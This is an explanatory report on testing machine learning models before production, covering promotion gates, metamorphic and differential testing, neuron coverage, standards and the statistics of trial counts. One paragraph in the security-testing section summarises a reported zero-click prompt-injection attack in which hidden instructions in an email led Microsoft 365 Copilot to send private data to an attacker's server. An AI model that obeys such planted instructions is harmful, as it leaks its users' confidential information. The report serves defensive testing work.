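# Robustness, security and privacy tests before a machine learning model is promoted to production

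## How a model reaches production, and where tests can stop it

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes partly from data. Engineers write a training procedure, and the procedure finds the rule that turns, for example, a patient's blood results into a risk score. It does this by adjusting a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in the data. Organisations often replace models because fresh data has arrived or a supplier has released a better one. The replacement may work worse than the old model, give an attacker a way in, or reveal something about the people whose data went into it. Owners use robustness, security and privacy tests to look for these faults before the model reaches users.

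The tests matter most for a model and surrounding software that have a named owner, recorded versions and a controlled route into production, where real users depend on the output. This report calls such a combination a managed AI system and uses two invented examples throughout. The hospital model, which a hospital trained on its own records, uses laboratory results and vital signs to predict which patients will deteriorate over the next day, so that nurses can check on them sooner. The email assistant, which a company built on a language model (a model that produces text) bought from a supplier, can read an employee's mail and send messages in the employee's name. The hospital holds its training data and can retrain its model when it likes. The company has no access to the supplier's training data, but it controls the standing instructions, the connected tools and whether to accept the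 supplier's next model.

### Training, held-out data and versions

To train the hospital model, engineers collect past admissions with known outcomes and set some aside as held-out data. They train the model only on the rest. The model's score on the held-out data estimates how well it will do on new patients. Its score on the training records would be a poor estimate, because a model with enough weights can store the outcomes of those records.

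How engineers divide the records between training and testing also matters. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on admissions from 2019 and 2020, so that the test patients came after the training patients, as they would in use. A random split across all the years would have put patients from the same month in both sets and hidden much of the change over time.

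Data scientists usually develop early versions of a model in a notebook, a document where they run code one step at a time and look at each result before continuing. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners about moving from notebooks to production. They argue that working in a notebook builds up a debt, because once the code runs unattended, somebody has to build automatic substitutes for the person who used to watch it. One interviewee wrote tests meant to "break the pipeline" when data quality fell too low. Others tried their models on samples that shifted from week to week. Automatic tests catch only the problems somebody thought to test for, so they can miss oddities that a person at the notebook might have noticed.

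When training ends, engineers store the result as a version. In *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, Alenezi (2026) lists six parts of a version: the code, a snapshot of the data, the definitions that turn raw records into model inputs, the weights, the prompt (the instructions given to a language model) and the environment in which it all runs. Behaviour depends on all six, so if the company rewords one line of the email assistant's standing instructions, it has a new version, even though the supplier's model has not changed.

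The software and settings used to run a model are easy to overlook, but they can change its output. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran one set of language-model weights under nine configurations of software and settings, on 500 prompts. Processing a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's top choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) on 1.0% of prompts. Swapping one implementation of the model's attention calculation for another, at low numerical precision, changed it on 8.0%. These changes occur because computers add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the sums slightly different. That can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Average scores hardly move because the changes are concentrated on prompts with such near ties. The model should therefore be tested as the production software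 will run it.

### Promotion and the gate

Promotion is the step at which a candidate version replaces or joins the version serving real users. Retraining a model should not automatically promote it. In *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, retraining "creates a candidate, not an automatic replacement"; reviewers compare the candidate with the current model, and the record shows who approved it. Conventional software has the same step, and *The Artifact Promotion Control Model* (2026), a case study of software releases, states that "the promotion boundary is where the checks go". Without those checks, the boundary gives a team an audit trail and a way to roll back, but no assurance about the version being promoted.

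A gate is a check that decides whether a candidate may be promoted. Alenezi gives the idea a simple mathematical form. The owner first writes a specification, consisting of an evaluation dataset, a list of measures (accuracy, delay, cost and so on) and a threshold for each. Call *A* the set of all versions that meet every threshold. The gate has to judge whether a candidate *c* belongs to *A*, and it has only a finite number of examples to judge from, so it will sometimes be wrong. It is statistically sound at level δ if

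Pr(gate accepts *c*, given that *c* is not in *A*) ≤ δ.

With δ at 0.05, an unacceptable candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing the gate. The definition doesn't limit how often the gate rejects acceptable candidates, so a gate that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness also doesn't cover properties that the owner left out of the specification. If no measure concerns attackers, a candidate can lie well inside *A* and still be easy to attack.

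A test is mandatory when its absence or failure blocks promotion, whether the rule comes from a law, a standard or the organisation itself. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which reports on the repeated retraining of a small language model, describes such a gate. A candidate must pass four checks on material it was not trained on, and an unmeasured check counts as failed. One check requires a statistically significant improvement over the current champion. Another forbids a drop of more than 0.05 in accuracy on the held-out questions of any earlier release. A third compares the serving software's answers with those obtained during testing and requires agreement on at least 75% of up to eight tasks. This guards only loosely against the discrepancy that Wu and Xu measured, since two answers in eight may differ. Designs for such gates are easier to find than evidence about them. In *Operationalizing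 Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies and found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

### Limited release, rollback and monitoring

A candidate that passes the gate seldom goes to all users at once. The owner can first run it in shadow, where it processes live inputs but nobody receives its outputs, and then release it to a small share of users. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) sets out a rule for ending this limited release. The new model stays only if its lead over the old one clears a threshold, counting only cases where one model was right and the other wrong. Otherwise, the old model is restored. The default threshold is lenient, since a candidate no better than the old model would still clear it about 16% of the time.

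Rollback restores an earlier version but cannot reverse the effects of the faulty one. *Phorecaster365* keeps the earlier model together with its matching input definitions and settings, because the model file alone would not reproduce the earlier service. Even restoring all of these does not change how people have already used the forecasts. Similarly, if a faulty version of the email assistant has sent a confidential attachment to a stranger, restoring last week's version does not retrieve it. These irreversible effects are the main reason to have a gate before production even when monitoring and rollback are available.

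A gate also cannot replace monitoring, which means observing the promoted version for as long as it is in use. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed a widely used commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as COVID-19 arrived. They compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, and the additional alerts may have been correct because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Correct or not, the alerts added to the nurses' workload.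 A gate in 2019 could not have tested the model under these conditions because the pandemic had not begun.

### Verification and validation

The designer of a gate has to decide whether it is for verification or validation, which the standards literature treats separately. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, takes its definitions of both from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Verification establishes whether a system meets its stated requirements, while validation establishes whether it meets the needs of its intended use, which depend on the user and the setting. The same document describes testing as one of several evaluation methods, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. The vocabulary is not settled, and NIST's August 2026 draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026)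 invited comment first on how to define these terms.

Suppose the hospital's specification requires an error below 5% in every age group and a score within two seconds. Checking that the model meets these limits is verification. Validation involves finding out whether the scores help a nurse on a night shift reach the right patient sooner, which cannot be determined from held-out records. For the email assistant, different organisations do the two tasks. The supplier can verify its language model against its own specification, but only the company can validate the whole assistant, because the supplier does not know what the company keeps in its mailboxes or whom the assistant may write to.

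A model can pass verification and fail validation. Pias, Afrose and colleagues, in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, examined whether models that predict death in hospital respond when a patient's condition becomes critical. Some models trained only on existing patient data failed to recognise about 66% of the injuries that could lead to death, according to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025). If such cases make up a small part of the held-out records, the average score can still be high, and the model will meet a specification that covers only the average.

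### Three families of test

Robustness tests check whether a model still works when its inputs change. The Toronto model had the kind of failure these tests are meant to catch. One hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and Subasri and colleagues found that the model then performed worse for several groups of patients, although nobody had attacked it. For patients with respiratory disease, the AUROC fell by 0.12. (The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

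Security tests check whether a system withstands deliberate attacks. Researchers at the security group Cato AI Labs found three ways to leak private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to work emails, chats and files (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). The attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to open it. When the victim later made an ordinary request, Copilot retrieved the email and passed data to the attacker's server. Microsoft closed the three routes between September and November 2026, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Like Copilot, the invented email assistant has access to private mail and a way to send data out.

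Privacy tests check whether a model reveals its training data. Leaks can begin well before training. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) warns that even teams that know they must remove personal details can leak them by accident, through programming errors or system changes as data moves through the pipeline. For example, if an export script fails to delete a phone number, the number stays in the training file and the model may learn it.

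### The ML Test Score

The paper that gives this warning is also an early and influential attempt to define the tests a machine learning system should pass before and after release. Its five authors worked at Google and drew on the company's production systems and interviews with 36 teams. They set out 28 tests in four groups of seven, covering data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so that a team can't make up for neglecting one area by excelling in another. A team with full marks for data, models and infrastructure but only one hand-run monitoring test scores 0.5, which the paper treats as a sign of possible "serious holes in reliability".

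One of the infrastructure tests requires an automated system to "bless" or "veto" the model after training, before it serves real traffic. Breck and colleagues distinguish between a gradual decline in quality over many versions and a sudden drop in one. They suggest detecting gradual declines with loose thresholds on a validation dataset, and sudden drops by comparing the model with the previous version under tighter thresholds.

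They apply the same thinking to slices, which are subsets of the data such as the users in one country. Overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%, and a global average will hide the fall. Their example of a release test sets two limits for each slice: the error must be below 5%, and it must have changed by less than 1% (read here as one percentage point) since the last release. An owner needs both limits. Suppose the hospital model's error for patients over 80 is 1%. With only the first limit, the next version could pass with an error of 4.9%, nearly five times as many mistakes. With only the second, six successive versions could each add 0.9 points and pass, leaving the error at 6.4%. These figures are illustrations, and the paper doesn't suggest that 5% is a safe error rate for a hospital.

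The rubric's only privacy test covers data handling. Access to the training pipeline should be as tightly controlled as access to the raw user data, and when a user requests deletion, it should extend to the training data and any model learned from it. Privacy takes priority when it conflicts with the speed of adding new inputs. These requirements are sensible, but a team could meet them and still release a model that repeats somebody's record, because the test doesn't include querying the finished model and checking its outputs.

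None of the 28 tests attacks the model in other ways either, such as by altering an input to fool it or planting a bad record in its training data. The omission is understandable because the rubric was developed mainly around models that make fast predictions on a server and retrain continuously, such as those that predict clicks on advertisements, and was meant to improve reliability and lower maintenance costs. Writing nine years later, Alenezi still uses the rubric to measure maturity, but says a release pipeline must also deal with tampering with training data, theft of models and hidden instructions to language models. He also concedes that the studies behind the newer practices are mostly reviews, interviews and reports from single organisations, which leaves the size of the benefit largely unmeasured.

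## How testing a learned model differs from testing conventional software

*The ML Test Score* adapts much of its advice from decades of practice in testing conventional programs, but some of that practice does not carry over to learned models. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveys 144 papers and compares the two kinds of testing in a table. According to the table, faults in conventional software lie in the code, behaviour usually stays fixed, developers define the correct answers, and false alarms are rare. In machine learning, faults can also lie in the data, behaviour changes over time, false alarms are common, and the amount of testing needed is listed as "unknown". A payroll program, which works out each employee's pay from hours, rates and tax rules, contrasts with the hospital model on most of these points.

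### No full specification and no answer key

The payroll program has a specification that covers every employee. Contracts and tax law determine what someone who worked 43 hours should receive, and a programmer turns those rules into code. Nobody can write such rules for the hospital model. The hospital trains a model because doctors cannot state exactly which combinations of blood results and vital signs lead to deterioration. The hospital can still set thresholds, such as an error below 5% in every age group, but these apply to averages over many patients and do not determine the right score for any one patient. Models that behave quite differently on new inputs can all meet the same thresholds, which researchers call underspecification.

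A tester also needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output for an input. For the payroll program, an accountant with a calculator will do. For the hospital model, the held-out records serve as an oracle for past patients, but there is none for a new patient or an invented input. Waiting a day for a new patient's outcome is only a partial solution, because a nurse who sees a high score may treat the patient in time. The record will then show a high score followed by no deterioration, just as it would after a false alarm. Even without treatment, one patient's outcome cannot show whether 30% was the right estimate of the risk.

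The difficulty of knowing whether a program's output is correct is older than modern machine learning. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, for which there is no oracle (a way to check the output) or working out the correct answer would take an impractical amount of effort. People often wrote such programs because they did not know the answer. The term is a little too strong, since a tester can still reject an impossible output, such as a risk of 140%. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) argues that learned models make the problem harder, because their outputs can also vary between runs and change as the models learn from more data.

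Past records are an imperfect oracle too. Seca (2021) points out in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that in machine learning the data acts as the oracle and may misrepresent the problem. If the hospital's records mark a patient as stable because nobody recorded a night-time emergency, a model that correctly predicted the emergency is scored as wrong. Two methods let a tester look for faults without knowing the correct answer for any input.

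### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing checks whether outputs relate to each other as they should when the input changes. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but knows that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, an equation called a metamorphic relation. If a program gives results for 1.3 and π − 1.3 that differ by more than rounding, the program is wrong.

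For the hospital model, the tester runs the model on a real patient's record and notes the score. The tester then changes the record in one chosen way, runs the model again and checks the two scores against the relation. Suppose the hospital's software accepts creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre. Changing a value of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre to its equivalent of about 133 micromoles per litre, with the correct label, should leave the score unchanged apart from rounding. If the score jumps, the software has probably mishandled the conversion.

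Another relation is that the predicted risk should not fall if a patient's blood oxygen saturation drops from 95% to 80% and everything else stays the same. The tester can check this without knowing the true risk at either level. The check would expose some of the insensitivity to worsening conditions that Pias and colleagues found.

The two relations support different conclusions. Seca distinguishes necessary properties, whose violation reveals a fault in the algorithm, from expected properties, whose violation reveals a gap between the algorithm's behaviour and what users expect. The unit relation is necessary, so it belongs to verification. The oxygen relation rests on a clinical expectation, so it belongs to validation. If it is violated, the tester should consult a doctor before anyone changes the model.

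Clinical expectations can be wrong. A high white blood cell count often indicates infection, so a fall from 18,000 cells per microlitre to 8,000 is usually good news. But a fall from 8,000 to 500 leaves the patient with almost no defence against infection, and a good model should raise the risk score. A tester who assumed that a lower count always means a lower risk would report a fault in a model that was behaving correctly. This is one way the false alarms in Zhang and colleagues' table arise.

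Relations can also test the training program. In one of the 21 that Seca lists, the tester adds an uninformative input, such as a column with the same value for every patient, and retrains the model. The predictions should stay much the same. Exact equality is often too strict, so testers set a tolerance within which two outputs count as equal.

Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dwarakanath and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and caught 71% of them with metamorphic relations. However, planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones, and a useless model can satisfy many relations. A hospital model that gave every patient a risk of 20%, for example, would pass both the unit test and the oxygen test. Metamorphic testing therefore supplements a test of accuracy on held-out records but cannot replace it. Writing the relations also takes work, as Marijan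 and Gotlieb note, and in a hospital clinicians do much of it.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, the tester gives the same inputs to several programs meant to do the same job and investigates the cases where their outputs differ. The other programs serve as what Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. The tester does not need to know the right answer in advance, because when a question has only one right answer and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

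Differential testing works best when the programs being compared implement the same algorithm and should therefore agree. Zhang and colleagues report that Alebiosu and colleagues used it to find 16 faults in 7 implementations of naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and 13 faults in 19 implementations of another standard method. The tool CRADLE ran 30 trained models on three deep-learning libraries and found 104 distinct inconsistencies, which led to 12 confirmed bugs. Most of the work in differential testing is finding the cause of each disagreement after the comparison.

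Models trained in different ways may disagree even when the code has no bugs. The hospital could train a second model with a different algorithm on the same records and have doctors review the patients on whom the models differ most. One model is probably wrong about each of these patients, but the comparison does not show which. Sometimes the problem is the label. Seca describes work by Liem and Panichella, who used disagreement among image classifiers to find doubtful labels. For example, a picture of a bucket full of oranges has two reasonable labels, but the dataset allows only one.

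Shared errors escape differential testing because they produce no disagreement. Suppose two models each make a yes-or-no prediction, and each is wrong about 10 patients in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1 patient in 100 on average, so comparing them exposes 9 of the first model's 10 errors. If both are wrong about the same 8 patients, the comparison exposes only 2. The second case is more realistic for the hospital, since both models learned from the same records and will tend to repeat the mistakes in those records. Even separately developed implementations of a conventional program can contain the same errors, as Marijan and Gotlieb note, citing a 1986 paper by John Knight and Nancy Leveson.

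### Where a fault lies and what a repair changes

When a test exposes a wrong payslip, the programmer can usually trace it to a line of code or a mistyped input. A learned model's wrong risk score could come from the data, if one laboratory's creatinine values entered the training file in the wrong unit; from the training program, if a bug matched some outcomes to the wrong patients; or from the framework, the library of ready-made routines that the training program calls. All three kinds of fault could cause the same slight loss of accuracy, and training may partly hide the fault by adjusting the weights to compensate.

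There is little evidence on how often each cause occurs. Zhang and colleagues summarise a study by Thung and colleagues of 500 bug reports from three open-source machine learning and text-processing projects. Wrongly implemented algorithms accounted for 22.6% of the bugs and data for 5.6%. These projects publish code for others to use, so their users mostly report faults in code. A hospital is likely to see a larger share of data faults, because problems such as a laboratory changing its units don't get filed as bug reports.

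Testing each part separately helps narrow the search. To check the training program, the hospital can invent a small dataset in which only heart rate determines the outcome, train on it and see whether the model recovers that pattern. The tester has an oracle here because they made up the pattern. To check the data, engineers can look for impossible values and for sudden changes from one month to the next. In a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, Nushi and colleagues had people correct one component's output by hand and then measured how much the whole system improved. If correcting a hundred patients' units by hand removes most of the errors, engineers can start with the units.

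The payroll program and the hospital model differ most in how they are repaired. If the program pays overtime at the wrong rate, the programmer can correct the rate without changing how sick pay is calculated. The hospital model has no line of code that deals with kidney patients. If it misses too many of them, the hospital can add more of their records and retrain it, but retraining can change any of the weights and therefore any patient's score. According to Zhang and colleagues, one team improved a model's accuracy by up to 3% by retraining it on inputs that had exposed faults, but average accuracy could rise by that much while accuracy for some groups fell.

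A retrained model therefore needs the whole set of tests again, including the comparisons by slice that Breck and colleagues recommend. Seca suggests keeping a hand-picked set of inputs on which every version must give the expected output. The hospital could choose fifty past patients whose diagnosis was certain, but it must keep them out of the training data. If engineers retrain on the patients the old model missed, they must also confirm the fix on other patients with the same condition.

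### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Testers of conventional software often use code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests, to judge whether they have tested enough. If no employee in a payroll program's tests works a night shift, the code for night-shift pay never runs, and the tests cannot reveal a fault in it. Coverage shows testers which code the tests have missed, but even full coverage doesn't prove the code correct, because a line that gives the right result for one input can give a wrong result for another.

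A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from code coverage. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which combines numbers from earlier units and passes on a result. The same code performs these calculations for every input, and only the numbers differ. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, a single random input ran 100% of the code.

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, proposed neuron coverage as a substitute. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test input:

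neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds *t* for at least one test input) ÷ (total number of neurons)

Neuron coverage varies with the tests and the network. Pei and colleagues found that a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. They took this as evidence that neuron coverage was a better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. But this variation may have nothing to do with faults. A line of payroll code implements a particular rule, which may be wrong, whereas a neuron usually contributes a little to many predictions, so activating it once reveals little about whether those predictions are right.

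Later experiments mostly failed to link higher coverage with better fault detection or greater robustness. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) rarely found significant correlations between several coverage measures and the number of faults that different test sets revealed. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found weak negative correlations (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one measure of robustness. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage revealed fewer defects and looked less natural.

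The early tools usually raised coverage by altering inputs, and some also searched for alterations that would make the network err. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this search, rather than the coverage, probably explains why the tools found so many faults. Consistent with this explanation, Yan and colleagues found that a coverage-driven method uncovered defects less effectively than one that used the network's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) set out to replicate their work.

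*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), however, measured coverage of critical pathways, the routes through a network that matter most to its decisions, and found that test sets covering more of them had a higher share of failed tests. This suggests that a better coverage measure might work, though it doesn't show that neuron coverage does.

Designing a better measure has proved difficult. One successor, called NLC, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower this score. In their single-neuron example, two test inputs produce outputs of +10 and −10, giving a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but then the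 result depends on the order of the tests. In the same example, the final score is 62.5 if the smaller outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Much of this evidence comes from networks that classify small images, so results could differ for tables of blood tests. Even so, the hospital has no good reason to include a neuron-coverage threshold in its gate. It would do better to count what it can connect to harm, such as how many patients over 80 or with kidney disease the tests include.

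### What ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adds to existing standards

Standards bodies have mostly extended the old methods. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, added a report on AI-based systems, *Software and systems engineering* (2020), to their existing 29119 series on software testing. The report covers metamorphic testing and lists neuron coverage along with five related measures. A measure's inclusion in a standards document does not prove that it finds faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment in which one of the five, sign-sign coverage, did badly. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, its correlation with the share of adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to make the model err) was −0.54.

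ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TS 42119-2), a technical specification published in November 2025, sets out how the 29119 series applies to AI. Testers who follow it must use the test processes in part 2 of the series and document their work according to part 3. Its approach is risk-based. The organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how serious each problem would be, ranks the problems and chooses tests to address them. Where testing would not help, the organisation can respond in another way, such as preparing a contingency plan.

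The payroll program would go through four common levels of testing: individual units of code, the connections between them, the complete system, and acceptance by its users. TS 42119-2 keeps these levels for AI systems and typically adds two between the first and the second. Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended setting. A hospital would address the risk of mixed-up measurement units mainly through data quality testing. It would use model testing for the risk of missing older patients, and integration testing for the risk that a score appears beside the wrong patient's name.

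According to the ISO/IEC specification, unit tests typically examine the code beneath a model and not the model as a whole, because a neural network, unlike conventional software, has no separate parts that each do their own job. The specification also calls for repeating the initial model tests periodically in production. Its definition of "ground truth", the label attached to an example, warns that a label may not match the real world, so a hospital could document every level of testing correctly and still be comparing its model's outputs with wrong answers.

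### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A software engineer might object that none of this is specific to machine learning. Scientists write simulations to get answers they do not already have. Compiler testers often run the same source code through several compilers and compare the results. Security testers have no complete list of the attacks a system must withstand, so a clean report means only that they found no vulnerabilities. Both substitutes for an oracle described above began in conventional software testing, and Weyuker's non-testable programs were conventional programs.

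The objection is right about the oracle problem, so owners of AI systems should hire people who have tested simulations and compilers. It is weaker on specification and repair. When two compilers give different results, engineers can usually consult the language definition to decide which is wrong, and then correct the faulty part. When two hospital models give different results for the same patient, the hospital has no such document to consult, and it cannot correct the faulty model by editing one rule. Some old payroll programs are so tangled that every repair breaks something else, so this too is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to affect the gate. After a small payroll fix, a team can often concentrate its tests on the code that changed, but after retraining a model, it cannot safely assume that any part of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

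Much of a managed AI system is conventional software, and its owner can sometimes choose whether to enforce a safeguard in ordinary code or rely on the model to follow it. Suppose an email assistant may send messages only to approved addresses. If the owner enforces this with code that checks every outgoing message, a tester can try an unapproved address and confirm that the message is blocked. If the owner only writes the rule into the assistant's standing instructions, the tester has to try many requests and estimate how often the language model follows it.

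## How many trials a pass requires

Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 300 requests that invite it to write to an unapproved address, and it refuses all of them. This result can show only, at a stated level of confidence, that the assistant breaks the rule less often than some limit on new requests that arise the same way as the test requests. The number of trials determines how low that limit can be.

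### When no trial fails

Let *p* be the unknown share of such requests on which the assistant breaks the rule. If the requests are independent of one another, the assistant gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean run becomes less likely as *p* grows, so the tester can rule out every *p* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The limit lies where

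(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean trials the limit is 0.99%, so the company can say, at 95% confidence, that the assistant breaks the rule on fewer than 1% of such requests. The 95% means that an assistant with a rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

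Ruling out rarer failures takes far more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to set an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, 2,995 for 0.1% and 299,572 for 0.001%. A model that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would get a clean result 59.4% of the time on a set of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

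One failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To claim a limit of 1% while allowing for one failure, the tester would have needed to plan 473 trials.

The usual error bar is misleading when a test records no failures. Its half-width is 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the measured failure rate, so it is zero when *r* is zero. After 20 trials without a failure, it would imply a failure rate of exactly zero, although the calculation above gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that even with 100, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one to the exact binomial calculation used here, which tends to give wider limits than necessary. Erring in that direction is reasonable for a gate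 that guards against serious harm.

### Measuring an error rate

The hospital model will certainly make some errors, and the hospital wants to know how many. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the true error rate is. For *n* independent cases, each scored between 0 and 1,

Pr(true error exceeds measured error by ε or more) ≤ exp(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for *n* gives

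*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ at 0.05 and ε at one percentage point, *n* is 2.996/0.0002, or about 15,000 cases. Halving ε to half a percentage point quadruples *n* to about 60,000, because ε is squared in the denominator.

The requirement is so much larger than 300 because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even at an error rate of 50%, where scores vary most. If the hospital already knows that the error rate is near 5%, a standard approximation gives about 1,300 cases. Hoeffding's figure is the safe choice when the owner has no prior estimate of the error rate.

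### Cases that resemble one another

Both formulas assume independent cases, but the cases in a test set often aren't independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small language model on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score across sets of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each set came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when each came from only ten, because a model that fails one variant of a problem tends to fail the others.

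Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how similar results are within a group. If the 300 requests to the email assistant were 30 ideas with ten wordings each, and ρ were only 0.1, they would be worth about 158 independent requests, and the limit would rise from 1% to roughly 1.9%. The hospital has the same problem when its test set contains many hourly scores from each patient. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the groups tripled the error bar on a reading test with many questions per passage.

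The owner must also decide which cases the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes statistical models for this purpose. NIST's *New Report* on the work distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Population accuracy has wider error bars because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not across the population. A gate nearly always needs the population figure, because users also ask questions that are not in the test.

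### One test set for 32 versions

Labelled cases are expensive, so teams reuse them. Suppose the hospital tests 32 successive versions on the same records, with a 5% chance of a wrong verdict each time. If those errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 81%. Engineers also change the next version after learning that one failed, so over time they may fit their choices to the quirks of those records.

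*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that handles both problems. In continuous integration, tests run automatically each time a developer submits a change. With ease.ml/ci, the owner writes a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", and sets an error margin, a confidence level and the number of versions to test. The software calculates how many labelled cases the owner must supply and raises an alarm when the test set needs replacing. The developers can then use the old set themselves.

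The correction depends on what the developers learn. If they see no results until the end, the 32 models do not depend on the test set. The chance that any verdict is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, so each test gets a share δ/32 of the permitted error. If they learn after each test whether the version passed, the calculation has to cover every model they might have submitted. There is one possible first model, two possible second models (one after a pass, one after a failure), four possible third models, and so on, which makes 2³² − 1 in all, or about 4.3 billion. Renggli and colleagues therefore divide δ by 2³². Since δ enters the sample size only through its logarithm, the result is large but not absurd. For a margin of one point, the formulas give:

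| Use of the test set | Permitted error per model | Cases at 95% confidence | Cases at 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | δ | 15,000 | 46,000 |
| 32 versions, results withheld | δ/32 | 32,300 | 63,400 |
| 32 versions, pass or fail reported each time | δ/2³² | 125,900 | 157,000 |
| 32 versions, a fresh set for each | δ/32 | 1.03 million in total | 2.03 million in total |

The corrections are sound, but they have conditions. The sample sizes bound the error in only one direction, while the system's written definition of its margin covers both, which would add about 3,500 cases to each of the first three rows. More importantly, the third row assumes that developers learn only one word about each version. The guarantee no longer holds if they also see the score or which patients the model got wrong.

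Many owners cannot collect 157,000 cases, which is more than the total number of patients in the Toronto study of seven hospitals described earlier. They can reduce the number needed by retiring the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so only one history is possible and the δ/32 row applies. *TAME* (2026) gives a formula for the situations in between, where the owner retires the set after a chosen number of promotions. With one model per round, one measured quantity and at most three promotions in 32 rounds, the formula requires about 119,000 cases at 99.99% confidence, with the margin covering both directions.

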